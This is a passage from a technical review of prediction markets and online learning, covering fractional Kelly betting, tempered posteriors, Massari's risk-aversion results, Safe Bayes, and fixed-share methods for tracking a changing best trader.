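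Bottazzi and Giachini also reran the simulation with λ = 0.01, using a million runs for each true probability, and found that the average price differed from it in most cases. Kets and colleagues had missed the gap because their error margins showed how much individual runs varied, which is much more than the average of a thousand runs would vary. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, repeated the experiment with three traders and found a second problem. Kets and colleagues had ignored the first 90,000 of 100,000 bets to let the market settle, but it needed more than 4 million. The table compares the average wealth shares for a true probability of 0.6.

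| Trader's belief | Share with the original run length | Share once the market has settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.668 |
| 0.8 | 0.392 | 0.332 |

With λ = 0.01, the trader who believes 0.3 falls behind the other two by only about 0.00002 nats per bet, or less than 2 nats in 90,000 bets, so all three traders appeared to survive in the original runs. Vandin and colleagues cite a proof, from the 2019 version of Bottazzi and Giachini's paper, that at most two can survive. The proof also corrects the 2016 version, which said that everyone survives if λ is small enough.

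The corrections hardly change the price, as both columns of the table imply an average of about 0.60. With the original run length, Vandin and colleagues could reliably detect a gap between the average price and the true probability only after narrowing their confidence intervals from 0.002 to 0.001, so the gap was around a tenth of a cent or less. Bottazzi and Giachini also confirmed, for two traders, the conjecture of Kets and colleagues that the price stops fluctuating and concentrates on the true probability as λ approaches zero.

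The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Small stakes let opposing errors offset each other, but the average price is exactly right only as stakes approach zero or by coincidence. Bottazzi and Giachini also object, more practically, that almost nobody bets so little. A λ of 0.01 corresponds to a relative risk aversion of between 75 and 120, while in a well-known 2002 experiment at most 6% of people had a value above 1.37. Half and quarter Kelly are more realistic, and at those stakes the error in the average price is much larger. The published version, *Far from the madding crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019), still concludes that the average price loses less information than any single belief when more than one trader survives.

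The benefit of smaller bets also depends on the rule that traders follow. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Betting, selection, and luck*, show that under many other rules, including constant relative risk aversion, luck alone can decide who ends up with all the money. Vandin and colleagues give an example with a true probability of 0.45. One trader believes 0.5 and bets more boldly than Kelly, with risk aversion γ = 0.5, and the other believes 0.2 and bets cautiously, with γ = 2. If early losses leave the bold trader poor, the price is close to 0.2, far below the 0.5 that trader believes. The bold trader then bets so much that the losses continue, even though 0.5 is closer to the true probability.

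The price can converge to the truth only if someone learns it. *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) proves that market forecasts converge to the true conditional expectations if some traders use a "survival" strategy, one that works against any mix of opponents. Bottazzi and Giachini deliberately left learning out because traders who could learn the true probability would all end up agreeing, which does not happen in real markets.

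Learning only from prices can make the market's prices less accurate. Bottazzi and Giachini considered a trader who gives up their own belief and uses the previous price instead. In their calculations, a trader too small to affect the price made money this way. But if one of the market's two traders does it, each new price lies between the last price and the other trader's fixed belief. The price therefore moves steadily towards that belief, whatever the outcomes, even if the imitator knew the true probability at the start.

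## When does learning more slowly than Bayes' rule predict better?

Fractional Kelly bettors slow the market's learning by keeping part of their money out of each bet. Statisticians often slow Bayes' rule in another way, by raising every likelihood to a power η below 1:

new weight ∝ old weight × likelihood^η

The result is a tempered posterior, also called a power posterior or fractional posterior (Jewson 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). The rule is the multiplicative-weights update from the section on regret, applied to log loss. With η = ½, each observation counts as half an observation. In the example of the two coin machines, one head raises machine B's weight from 0.5 to 0.667 under Bayes' rule, but only to 0.586 with η = ½. It then takes a second head to reach 0.667.

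### Risk aversion as a learning rate

Tempered posteriors also arise in a market whose traders plan ahead and share a constant relative risk aversion γ. Such a trader's utility from consuming c is c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), with log utility as the case γ = 1. In *Price Probabilities*, Massari studies an economy where these traders have the same discount factor β and can buy contracts at the start on every possible sequence of future outcomes. Total consumption is always 1, so a trader's consumption is also their share of the total.

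Let p_i(h) be the probability that trader i gives to a sequence h of t outcomes, and let q(h) be today's price for one unit of consumption after that sequence. At the best plan, the last dollar adds the same expected utility wherever the trader spends it, including today:

β^t p_i(h) c_i(h)^(−γ) / q(h) = c_i(0)^(−γ)

Solving for the trader's consumption after h gives

c_i(h) = c_i(0) × (β^t p_i(h) / q(h))^(1/γ)

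Since β^t and q(h) are the same for everyone, the shares are proportional to c_i(0) × p_i(h)^(1/γ), which is a tempered posterior with η = 1/γ. Traders with γ = 2 give each observation half weight, and traders with γ = ½ give it double weight. When γ is below 1, shares move faster than under log utility, as the formula and a footnote in Massari's paper show. Massari mistakenly writes in the introduction that they move more slowly.

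The result changes if traders enter a separate market for each event and must spend a fixed budget there. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, worked out this case. If outcome s occurs, trader i's wealth becomes

w_i (p_i(s)/m_s)^(1/γ) / Z_i, where Z_i = Σ_r m_r (p_i(r)/m_r)^(1/γ)

The divisor Z_i keeps the trader within budget. Under log utility, Z_i equals 1 for everyone. When γ is above 1, Z_i is below 1 for any trader who disagrees with the price, and it shrinks as the disagreement grows. These traders therefore end up with more than tempering would give them. Suppose traders A and B have γ = 2 and equal wealth, and A gives each event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.4. After one event that happens and one that doesn't, A has 44.6% of the money, compared with 44.9% under tempering.

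The difference is small here but can determine which traders survive. In the economy with long-term plans, the log of the ratio between two traders' shares changes by 1/γ times the difference in their log losses, so the more accurate trader ends up with everything for any γ. In a series of one-period markets, Z_i depends on the price, which depends on who is rich. As a result, several traders can survive, or luck can determine the winner, in the simulations described in the last section.

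### Massari's alternating sequence

Massari turns prices into forecasts by looking one step ahead. If the traders' current shares are c_i, the price of consumption after the next outcome s is βu_s, where

u_s = (Σ c_i p_i(s)^(1/γ))^γ

Under log utility this is β times the usual weighted average, and the u_s add up to 1. For other values of γ they generally don't, so Massari divides each one by their sum. This can produce a forecast that no trader would endorse. Suppose two equally rich traders give three outcomes probabilities of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With γ = 2, the market's probability for the first outcome is 0.211, although both traders put it at 0.2.

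To see how γ affects accuracy, Massari considers two traders with equal initial shares. In every round, one puts the probability of outcome *a* at 1/3 and the other puts it at 2/3. The outcomes alternate: *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on. Before each odd-numbered round, the traders have equally good records and the forecast is ½. Before each even-numbered round, *a* has occurred once more than *b*, so the trader who favours *a* is ahead, but the next outcome is *b*.

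| Relative risk aversion | Forecast for a in even rounds | Total log loss over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| γ close to 0 | 2/3 | 896 |
| γ = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 5/9 | 752 |
| γ = 2 | 9/17 | 723 |
| γ = 10 | 0.506 | 699 |
| Constant forecast of ½, for comparison | 1/2 | 693 |

With γ close to 0, the market follows whichever trader has the better record, and is badly wrong every other round. Bayes' rule predicts exactly as well as either trader. The market with γ = 2 predicts better than both traders, and its lead over Bayes' rule grows by about 29 nats every 1,000 rounds.

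Massari proves that this pattern holds for any finite number of traders. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the market's total log loss stays within a constant of the Bayesian mixture's for any γ. If the Bayesian posterior never settles on one trader, the gap between the market's loss and that of Bayes' rule grows without limit, with the market doing better if everyone's γ is above 1 and worse if everyone's γ is below 1. A market with γ above 1 never falls more than a constant behind Bayes' rule, whatever the outcomes.

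### Where the gain comes from

When all traders share the same γ, the algebra is short. Multiply together the u_s of the outcomes that occurred over T rounds. The intermediate shares cancel, and the product is (Σ c_i(0) p_i(h)^(1/γ))^γ, which is at least c_i(0)^γ p_i(h) for every trader i. If the market forecast with the u_s themselves, its total log loss L would therefore satisfy

L ≤ L_i + γ ln(1/c_i(0))

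This is the guarantee for fractional Kelly bettors with λ = 1/γ. But when γ is above 1, the u_s add up to less than 1 whenever traders with different beliefs both have a share, so dividing by the sum raises the forecast for every outcome, including the one that occurs. In the alternating example, the gain is about 0.029 nats per round, and it continues indefinitely because neither trader ever loses their share.

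The sum times β is the price of a sure unit of consumption one period ahead. Traders who disagree all think the market offers them good bets, so they feel richer. When γ is above 1, this makes them want to consume more now and save less. The price of future consumption then falls, which means the interest rate rises.

Learning more slowly than Bayes' rule adds little loss when one trader is clearly best. If outcome a occurs every time, the market with γ = 2 ends up 1.21 nats behind the better trader, compared with 0.69 for Bayes' rule, a one-off extra loss of about half a nat.

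But the gain is large only in unusual conditions. If a fair coin decides each outcome, the two traders are still equally accurate on average, and Massari's theorem still applies. However, the lead of heads over tails often grows large in either direction, so one trader holds almost all the wealth for long stretches. Over 10,000 tosses, the market with γ = 2 beats Bayes' rule by about 25 nats on average, compared with 286 when the outcomes alternate. A constant forecast of ½ would beat Bayes' rule by about 560 nats on the same tosses.

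If the traders are not equally accurate, even this gain stops growing, because the posterior converges on the better trader and every γ then gives the same forecasts. So when outcomes are independent and beliefs are fixed, the gain can keep growing forever only if at least two traders are exactly tied for most accurate.

Another option is to add a third trader who believes the probability is ½. Over 1,000 alternating rounds, three equally rich Kelly bettors would have a total log loss of at most 694, compared with 723 for the slow market. Massari accepts that a larger set of hypotheses can do better, but objects that the comparison is then no longer between two ways of using the same information. This objection is fair when comparing learning rules, but someone who only wants good forecasts and can think of the missing hypothesis would do better to add it.

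### Safe Bayes

In 2012, the statistician Peter Grünwald proposed Safe Bayes, a method that learns η from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested it in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* on a problem where ordinary Bayes fails. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. After heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. After tails, they set both x and y to exactly zero. The best curve through such data is a flat line, which the statistical model included, but the model wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere.

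Although the points without noise lie exactly on the right line, ordinary Bayes fitted a wiggly curve and predicted badly when given 100 data points and polynomials of up to degree 50. In related experiments, the posterior moved to ever more complicated models as the data grew. Safe Bayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. On data that fitted the model's assumptions, it did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes.

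Safe Bayes tries several values of η, such as 1, ½ and ¼. For each one, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and records a loss on the next one. It then picks the η with the lowest total. The loss it records is the hypotheses' average loss, weighted by the posterior:

Σ w_i ℓ_i, instead of −ln(Σ w_i p_i)

In a market, the first is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' losses and the second is the loss of the price. The two are close if traders who agree hold most of the money, so Safe Bayes tends to select values of η that concentrate the posterior on hypotheses that predict well individually. In Massari's alternating example, it would select the smallest η available, because any faster learning moves weight to the wrong trader before every even round.

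Grünwald and van Ommen found that the second loss tends to select an η close to 1, which doesn't fix the problem. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) warns that treating η as one more unknown with its own prior can also fail badly if all the hypotheses are wrong. The reason is what Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, in which a mixture of bad hypotheses has a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. A method that rewards the mixture's low log loss then doesn't favor dropping the bad hypotheses. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), this can happen when the set of hypotheses is misspecified and also leaves out mixtures of its own members. The traders in Massari's example form such a set.

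Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is "just fine" for log loss. They recommend Safe Bayes for other tasks, such as predicting y with a small squared error or judging how large the errors will be. Massari presents his result as an extension of theirs, showing that slower learning can improve log loss too. The two positions are compatible because Bayes' rule only guarantees a log loss close to that of the best single hypothesis, and in Massari's example that hypothesis predicts poorly and a slower rule beats it.

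### Does the choice of η matter for forecasts?

Learning more slowly than Bayes' rule often doesn't improve predictions once there is enough data. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that if the posterior concentrates, every η within a fixed positive range soon gives nearly the same predictions, even if the model is wrong. In simulations with normally distributed data, they varied η from 0.01 to 100 and found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range, even with moderate amounts of data. Choosing η by cross-validation, which scores predictions on data points left out of the fit, worked poorly, and in small samples the chosen value was mostly zero or infinity.

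Their condition fits Massari's theorem that slower learning brings an unlimited gain only if the posterior does not settle. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) adds that tempered and ordinary posteriors settle on the same hypotheses, if they settle at all. In small samples, η can still affect forecasts. McLatchie and colleagues found that it did so for a yes-or-no event even after 100 observations.

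Much of the recent work on η aims instead to state uncertainty correctly. Jewson explains that a wrong model can produce a posterior that is too narrow, so its 95% intervals contain the best parameter value less than 95% of the time. An η below 1 widens these intervals. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for η with this goal. Jewson points out that a single η generally can't correct the intervals for every parameter at once.

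Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, instead learn η from data they hold back from the main analysis. Their criterion for good predictions and their criterion for covering the best parameter value can favour different values of η. Another proposal is to choose η by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this fails in a standard linear model with normal errors. If the size of the noise is known, the check gives the same result for every η. If the size of the noise is unknown and the prior is a standard uninformative one, the result doesn't depend on the data.

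### Tempering compared with fractional Kelly

Tempering and fractional Kelly betting have almost the same effect when traders roughly agree. In the example with traders A and B, if the event happens, A's share rises to 0.583 with half Kelly bets and to 0.586 with η = ½. The two rules diverge when traders disagree strongly. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, and for each event in a series, one gives a probability of 0.99 and the other gives 0.01. The table shows how the share of the trader who says 0.01 changes.

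| What happens | Full Kelly | Half Kelly (λ = ½) | Tempered (η = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event occurs | 0.010 | 0.255 | 0.091 |
| Two events in a row occur | 0.0001 | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Ten events in a row occur | about 10^(−20) | 0.0005 | about 10^(−10) |
| One event occurs, the next does not | 0.500 | 0.613 | 0.500 |

Unlike half Kelly betting, tempering doesn't limit how much a trader can lose on one event, because the square root of an enormous likelihood ratio can still be enormous. But tempering gives old and new outcomes equal weight, so in the last row the trader's share returns to one half.

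The more important difference appears when the true probability lies between the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair and the two hypotheses give heads 0.4 and 0.7. The first is closer to the truth, so Bayes' rule and tempering both end up forecasting 0.4, and their expected log loss is 0.020 nats per toss higher than if they forecast the true probability. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, analyses a learner who updates the weights on the hypotheses by the fractional Kelly rule, with α in place of λ. If α is below 2/3, the weights in this example never settle on either hypothesis. In a simulation with α = 0.2, the forecast stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time.

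Massari then lets this learner trade against a Bayesian who has the same hypotheses, information and patience. The slow learner never loses everything to the Bayesian, whatever the outcomes. Its total log loss can exceed the Bayesian's by at most ln(1/w)/α, where w is the smallest prior weight. With two equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.2, this limit is 3.5 nats. If some blend of the hypotheses is more accurate than any one of them, and α is small enough, the Bayesian eventually loses everything to the slow learner. Unlike the gain from tempering, this advantage doesn't require the hypotheses to be equally accurate.

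In many experiments, people have revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Psychologists and economists usually treat this as a bias, but Massari argues that it may be a sensible protection against having the wrong set of hypotheses. The theorems support this only when some blend of a learner's hypotheses predicts better than any one of them. In *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani compared four learning rules under two kinds of misspecification and found no general ranking of their long-run performance.

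## How can a market follow a best trader who changes over time?

The regret bounds so far compare a market with one trader over the whole series of bets. If different traders are best at different times, wealth in a market of Kelly bettors can be slow to move to the new best trader. Suppose traders A and B, who give each event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, start with equal wealth, and the first 20 events all happen. Each one doubles A's wealth relative to B's, so B is left with about a millionth of the money. Then the events stop happening. Each failure triples B's wealth relative to A's, but B needs 13 failures in a row to overtake A.

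Bayes' rule assumes that one hypothesis is right throughout, and after 20 successes the evidence for A is overwhelming. The rule is working correctly, but the assumption is wrong here. Fractional Kelly betting weakens the assumption by slowing the movement of wealth, which also makes the price give less weight to old outcomes, but the remedy below deals with changes directly.

### Taxing wealth and sharing it out

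Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced an algorithm called fixed share. After each round it updates the experts' weights by the usual rule and then moves a small part of the weight from every expert to the others. For a market with N traders, let ŵ_i be the wealth share that Bayes' rule gives trader i when a bet settles. The share for the next bet is then

w_i ← (1 − α) ŵ_i + α/N

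We can read this as a tax. The exchange takes a fraction α of everyone's wealth and divides the proceeds equally among the traders, which moves money from rich traders to poor ones. Afterward, each of the N traders has at least α/N of the total wealth.

The table shows what a tax of 10% does in the example, with B's share measured after the payment.

| | B's share, no tax | Next price, no tax | B's share, 10% tax | Next price, 10% tax |
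|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 successes | 0.000001 | 0.800 | 0.095 | 0.762 |
| Then 1 failure | 0.000003 | 0.800 | 0.265 | 0.694 |
| 2 failures | 0.000009 | 0.800 | 0.518 | 0.593 |
| 5 failures | 0.0002 | 0.800 | 0.902 | 0.439 |
| 13 failures | 0.603 | 0.559 | 0.927 | 0.429 |

B's share never falls below about 0.095, however long the run of successes, because at that level B's gain from the tax cancels out B's loss on each bet. B therefore leads after two failures instead of 13. Over the 33 bets, the price has a total log loss of 15.3 with the tax and 25.2 without it. Neither trader alone has a loss below 25.0, while someone who followed A for the first 20 bets and B for the last 13 would have had a loss of 11.1.

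Descriptions of fixed share differ on whether an expert can "switch" to itself. The formula above allows it, because every trader gets back part of their own tax. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) uses the same convention. In Herbster and Warmuth's original version, each trader's tax goes only to the others. The algorithm is the same, but a rate of α here corresponds to α(N − 1)/N in the original. With two traders, a 10% tax here is a 5% tax there.

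At α = 0, fixed share is Bayes' rule. At α = 1, it makes everyone equally rich before every bet, and the price is the plain average of the traders' beliefs. Setting α = 1 would have been the better choice in the earlier example where two traders took turns being right.

### Why the tax is still Bayes' rule

The tax follows from applying Bayes' rule to a larger set of hypotheses, in which the best trader can change from one bet to the next. Each hypothesis is a sequence of best traders, one for each bet, such as "A for 20 bets, then B for 13".

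The prior over these sequences gives each of the N traders an equal chance of being the trader for the first bet. Before each later bet, the current trader stays with probability 1 − α. With probability α, the next trader is drawn uniformly from all N, including the current one.

Let w_i be the probability, given all past outcomes, that trader i is the right one for the coming bet. The Bayesian mixture forecast is then Σ w_i p_i, which is also the market price. When the bet settles, Bayes' rule updates each w_i to ŵ_i. Trader i is the right one for the next bet if i was right and stays, which has probability (1 − α) ŵ_i, or if a fresh draw picks i, which has probability α/N. The sum of these two probabilities is the fixed-share formula, so fixed share makes exactly the same forecasts as a Bayesian who considers every possible sequence of traders.

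We can check this by hand with two bets. With α = 0.1, the sequences AA and BB each have a prior probability of 0.475, and AB and BA each have 0.025. If the first event happens, we multiply the sequences that start with A by 0.8 and those that start with B by 0.4. This gives 0.38 for AA, 0.02 for AB, 0.01 for BA and 0.19 for BB, which add up to 0.6. The sequences with B in second place make up 0.21 of this total, or 35%. The tax also gives B 35%, because B's share first falls from a half to a third, and 0.9 × ⅓ + 0.05 = 0.35.

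With two traders and 33 bets, there are more than eight billion possible sequences of best traders, but the market only has to track two wealth shares. This works because the prior probability that a trader will be best next depends only on which trader is best now, not on how long that trader has been best. Such a model is called a hidden Markov model, and the tax formula is an instance of the forward algorithm, the standard method for computing its predictions.

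### What each change of leader costs

Since fixed share is a Bayesian mixture, its total log loss L can exceed that of any hypothesis by at most the logarithm of 1 divided by that hypothesis's prior probability. Take a sequence of traders for T bets that changes k times. Its prior probability is at least

(1/N)^(k+1) × α^k × (1 − α)^(T−1−k)

The true figure is slightly higher, because a trader can also stay in place through a fresh draw that picks the same trader again. If L_S is the total loss of someone who follows the sequence, taking logarithms gives

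L ≤ L_S + (k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))

The term (k + 1) ln N is the loss from having to find the right trader, once at the start and again after each change. The term k ln(1/α) is the loss from the changes themselves, which the prior treats as unlikely when α is small. The last term is the loss from allowing for a change whenever none occurs. Koolen and van Erven (2010) give a short proof along these lines in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*. If each switch must be to a different trader, (k + 1) ln N becomes ln N + k ln(N − 1), which is nearly the same when there are many traders.

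The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes and for every way of dividing the bets among the traders, including the best one in hindsight. In the example with A and B, the bound on regret against following A and then B is 7.0 nats, and the actual regret was 4.2 nats.

With 100 traders, 10,000 bets and ten changes, the bound is smallest when the rate is α = k/(T − 1), or about one in a thousand. The three terms are then 51, 69 and 10 nats, for a total of 130, or 0.013 per bet. The second and third terms add up to 79 nats. The logarithm of the number of ways to place ten changes among the 9,999 gaps between bets is 77 nats. So under fixed share, the loss from not knowing when the changes happen is at most about 2 nats more than the information needed to list their dates.

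Setting the tax too high is worse than setting it too low. If α is a hundred times the best value, the bound in this example rises from 130 to about 1,126 nats, because every trader pays the tax on every bet. If α is a hundred times too small, the bound rises only to 166, because the market adapts more slowly to each of the ten changes but traders pay almost no tax between them.

### Traders who are learning too

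The tax gives money back to traders who have fallen behind, but it does not change their beliefs. This can be a problem if the traders learn from past outcomes. A trader who has estimated a probability from 1,000 old events will revise the estimate only slowly after the true probability changes, however much money the exchange gives them.

Koolen and van Erven studied this with artificial data divided into ten sections of 100 outcomes. In each section the outcomes rose steadily at one of two speeds. Two experts each assumed a different one of these speeds and tried to learn the current level. Experts who learned from all the data predicted far worse than fresh copies that saw only their own section. Koolen and van Erven then built versions of fixed share that reset the experts' beliefs as well as their weights. The regret bound has the same additional terms as before, but the benchmark is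 now a sequence of experts who each learn only from their own section.

Resetting beliefs is not always an improvement. If the same pattern holds throughout and the traders differ only in how fast they learn it, each trader should learn from all the data. The market can then gain by shifting wealth from quick learners, who do best early on, to slow ones who eventually become more accurate.

### The cost when nothing changes

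If A remains the best trader forever, the tax only makes the market's predictions worse. In the example, a long run of successes leaves the price at 0.762 rather than 0.8, so the market loses about 0.049 nats per bet relative to A. The untaxed market never falls more than 0.69 nats behind A in total, but the taxed market is further behind than that after four bets. For any constant α, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of bets.

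Lowering the tax over time is one way to limit the cost. In *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) calculated how this affects adaptive regret, which is the market's loss over a given stretch of bets minus the loss of the best trader in that stretch. The table applies their formulas to 100 traders. The rates are probabilities of moving to a different trader, as in Herbster and Warmuth's version, and t is the bet number.

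| Switching rate | Limit on regret over bets 1 to 10,000 | Limit on regret over bets 5,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes' rule) | 4.6 | none |
| 0.001 | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| 1/t | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1/(t ln t) | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| 1/t² | 5.3 | 21.6 |

The first column of limits applies if one trader is best throughout, and the second if a trader who may have lost everything by bet 5,000 is best from then on. Bayes' rule alone doesn't protect the market in the second case. With a tax rate of 1/t², the tax adds less than one nat to the market's loss, however long the series is, because the rates have a finite sum. But the later a change comes, the less tax money there is to restore the new leader's wealth.

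A rate of 1/t doesn't require guessing how many changes there will be. With ten changes in 10,000 bets, the limit is 152 nats, compared with 130 for the best constant rate. Koolen and de Rooij show that a rate that falls fast enough is useful when the changes stop after a while, as in the example of the quick and slow learners.

The market can also learn α from the data. Koolen and de Rooij describe a method by Paul Volf and Frans Willems that treats each gap between bets as a coin toss, where heads means a fresh draw. It estimates the coin's bias with the starting weights that Krichevsky and Trofimov used for predicting coin tosses. Over T bets, it loses at most ln 2 + ½ ln T more than the best constant α, or 5.3 nats for 10,000 bets. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, likewise finds that tuning α adds only as much loss as estimating the bias of a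 coin. But Volf and Willems's method keeps separate weights for every possible number of changes so far, so the computation per bet keeps growing. A faster method runs fixed share at about √T well-chosen rates and takes a Bayesian mixture of the results.

Herbster and Warmuth also proposed a variable-share method for losses that can't exceed 1, such as squared error. It taxes each trader according to the trader's latest loss, so a trader who predicted perfectly pays nothing. The regret then depends on the total loss of the best sequence of traders rather than on the number of bets, so it stays small when that sequence predicts well. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the method has no useful guarantee for log loss. If one trader is certain and right while the others lose everything, that trader pays no tax, so the others receive no money and can't recover.

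### Can any other rule adapt faster?

Adamskiy and colleagues studied adaptive regret, which measures regret on each stretch of bets. They proved that for any algorithm, some version of fixed share, possibly with a changing rate, has worst-case regret at least as low on every stretch. The choice of rate trades off regret on early stretches against late ones, or on short stretches against long ones. Giving up all guarantees for early bets could lower the limits on regret for later bets by at most a constant.

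The reason is that the weights have to add up to one. To guard against a sudden change, an algorithm must give every trader some weight before every bet. Any weight it gives to the others is taken from the current leader, which adds to the loss on every bet the leader gets right.

The researchers also found that two other approaches lead back to fixed share. In one, a new Kelly market opens before every bet with all traders equally rich, and the forecast is an average of all the markets' prices, weighted by how well each market has predicted. The growing number of markets don't have to be tracked separately, because adding up each trader's weight across them gives fixed share with α = 1/t. The other approach adds copies of each trader who stay out of the market until a certain date and then start to bet.

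These guarantees concern the worst case within each stretch. They do not account for what an algorithm could gain by learning how often changes occur or whether they cluster. Koolen and de Rooij describe a model for clustered changes in which the probability of a change depends on the time since the last one.

### Paying the tax to earlier leaders

Under fixed share, every trader receives the same amount, which makes sense if nothing is known about who will be best next. But if the traders' beliefs are evenly spaced and the true probability drifts slowly, the next leader is likely to be a neighbour of the current one. Koolen and de Rooij analyse an update that mostly moves weight between neighbours. The market's extra loss relative to a sequence of traders then depends on the total distance between successive traders in the sequence, rather than the number of changes.

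Another common situation is that conditions come back. One trader may be best in recessions and another in booms, while thousands of others are never best. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, handle this by paying the tax according to past wealth. In its simplest form, their update is

w_i ← (1 − α) ŵ_i + α × (average of trader i's earlier wealth shares)

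where the average covers the shares after each earlier bet, before tax, together with the starting share. Suppose there are 100 traders, α is 0.1, and a trader who now has almost nothing owned nearly all the money during a third of the past bets. Fixed share would pay this trader 0.1% of all wealth after each bet. Mixing past posteriors pays about 3.3%, so the trader needs far less new evidence to take the lead again. Bousquet and Warmuth also propose a version that gives more weight to recent wealth shares, in proportion to one over the number of bets since then.

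They tested the recent-weighted version on artificial data with 20,000 experts and squared error. In one experiment, three experts took turns being best over 1,400 rounds, with a change every 200 rounds. Fixed share took equally long to recover after every change, while the recent-weighted version recovered faster whenever an earlier leader came back. When ten experts led in turn and the cycle repeated three times, fixed share did slightly better during the first cycle, when every leader was new, and worse afterwards. In a third experiment, one expert led for 200 rounds at a time and another for only 50. Fixed share could not raise the second expert's weight quickly enough and did worse than an algorithm that never switches. In the recent-weighted version, the second expert's weight rose a little further in each 50-round section, and after about five of these sections the algorithm could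 follow the switch in time.

In theory, the method's advantage is that it incurs the regret of finding a trader among all N only once for each member of the small group of leaders. But it also incurs regret after every change, when it has to identify the right point in the past. Suppose three traders out of a million take turns in the lead and there are 99 changes in 10,000 bets. With α set to the frequency of changes, the limit on regret is about 1,940 nats for fixed share and 1,350 for the recent-weighted version. With only 100 traders, the limits are about 1,020 and 1,320, so fixed share has the better guarantee. Remembering past leaders therefore helps mainly when there are many traders.

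### A Bayesian learner that keeps every hypothesis alive

The same problem arises inside a single trader who weighs several hypotheses. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* proves that one change in the true probabilities can make a Bayesian trader's regret grow in proportion to the number of bets. Suppose an event has a probability of 75% for 2,000 bets and then 25% for 1,000 bets, and the trader's two hypotheses are these probabilities. After the first 2,000 bets, the trader is so sure of 75% that the next 1,000 are not enough to reverse that belief. Compared with someone who knew about the change, the trader loses about 0.55 nats on each of the last 1,000 bets, or roughly 550 nats in total.

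The paper's remedy is a regularised update. After bet t, the trader applies Bayes' rule, adds 1/t² to the weight of each of the K hypotheses, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

w_i ← (ŵ_i + 1/t²) / (1 + K/t²)

The trader in the example then starts the last 1,000 bets with a weight of at least about one in four million on the new probability. The trader typically takes around 30 bets to recover and loses about 15 nats. In the example with A and B, B would take the lead after five failures, compared with two under the 10% tax and 13 under Bayes' rule.

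The paper proves two bounds on regret, both assuming that the data always come from one of the trader's hypotheses. If the true hypothesis never changes, regret stays below a constant with high probability, however many bets there are. If the bets fall into n periods with a different true hypothesis in each, regret is of order n ln T, again with high probability.

A little algebra shows that this update is fixed share with a falling rate, α = K/(t² + K). The paper describes earlier adaptive methods, by contrast, as having regret that grows over time even without changes. That is not true of all of them, because Adamskiy and colleagues had already shown that fixed share with a rate of 1/t² adds less than one nat of regret when nothing changes. Their bounds also hold for every sequence of outcomes, not just with high probability.

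The constant in the new method's guarantee depends on the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, the fixed-share argument limits regret to about 1.7 nats if the best one never changes. With 100, the limit rises to about 31 nats, compared with 4.6 for Bayes' rule, because adding 1/t² to so many weights almost evens them out during the first few bets. The standard rate of 1/t² avoids most of this extra regret.

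### Would the tax work on a real exchange?

The proofs above are about the weights in an algorithm. The tax is an interpretation of the formula, and none of these works shows that a real exchange could follow changing conditions by taxing its customers. If traders keep making the Kelly bet with whatever money they have, prices must follow fixed share, but the algebra doesn't establish whether traders would keep betting this way.

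A trader who expects the payment has reason to bet differently, because it arrives whatever the outcome and so works like insurance. In the first bet between A and B, each has 60 dollars and expects to get 6 dollars back from a 10% tax. To maximise expected log wealth after tax, A would buy about 56 contracts instead of 50. If both traders plan only one bet ahead and can borrow against the payment, these larger bets still produce the same prices as fixed share. Traders who plan further ahead would also consider that later taxes will take part of today's winnings, which the formula leaves out.

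Equal payments are also easy to exploit. On an exchange with 100 accounts, someone who opened another 100 would collect about half of all the tax money without predicting anything. In real markets, people who lose money can deposit more from their salaries, which gives them a weaker kind of second chance. But these deposits need not be a fixed fraction of total wealth or be spread equally over all traders.

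The tax is easier to carry out when one person owns all the accounts. Koolen and de Rooij note that fixed share and related methods also work as investment strategies, with the same limits on regret. An investor who divides money among several fund managers can take a fraction α from each account after each trading day and split the total equally among the accounts. Before trading costs, this investor ends up close to the best sequence of managers, as long as that sequence doesn't switch managers too often. Cover's investor, who never moves money between managers, ends up close to the best single manager.

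## Why can a trader who learns well still lose everything?

Most of the traders so far have had fixed beliefs, so only the market learned. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* compares Kelly bettors who learn from past outcomes in different ways. Some of them end up with none of the money even though their forecasts converge to the true probability.

### Wealth as a difference in regret

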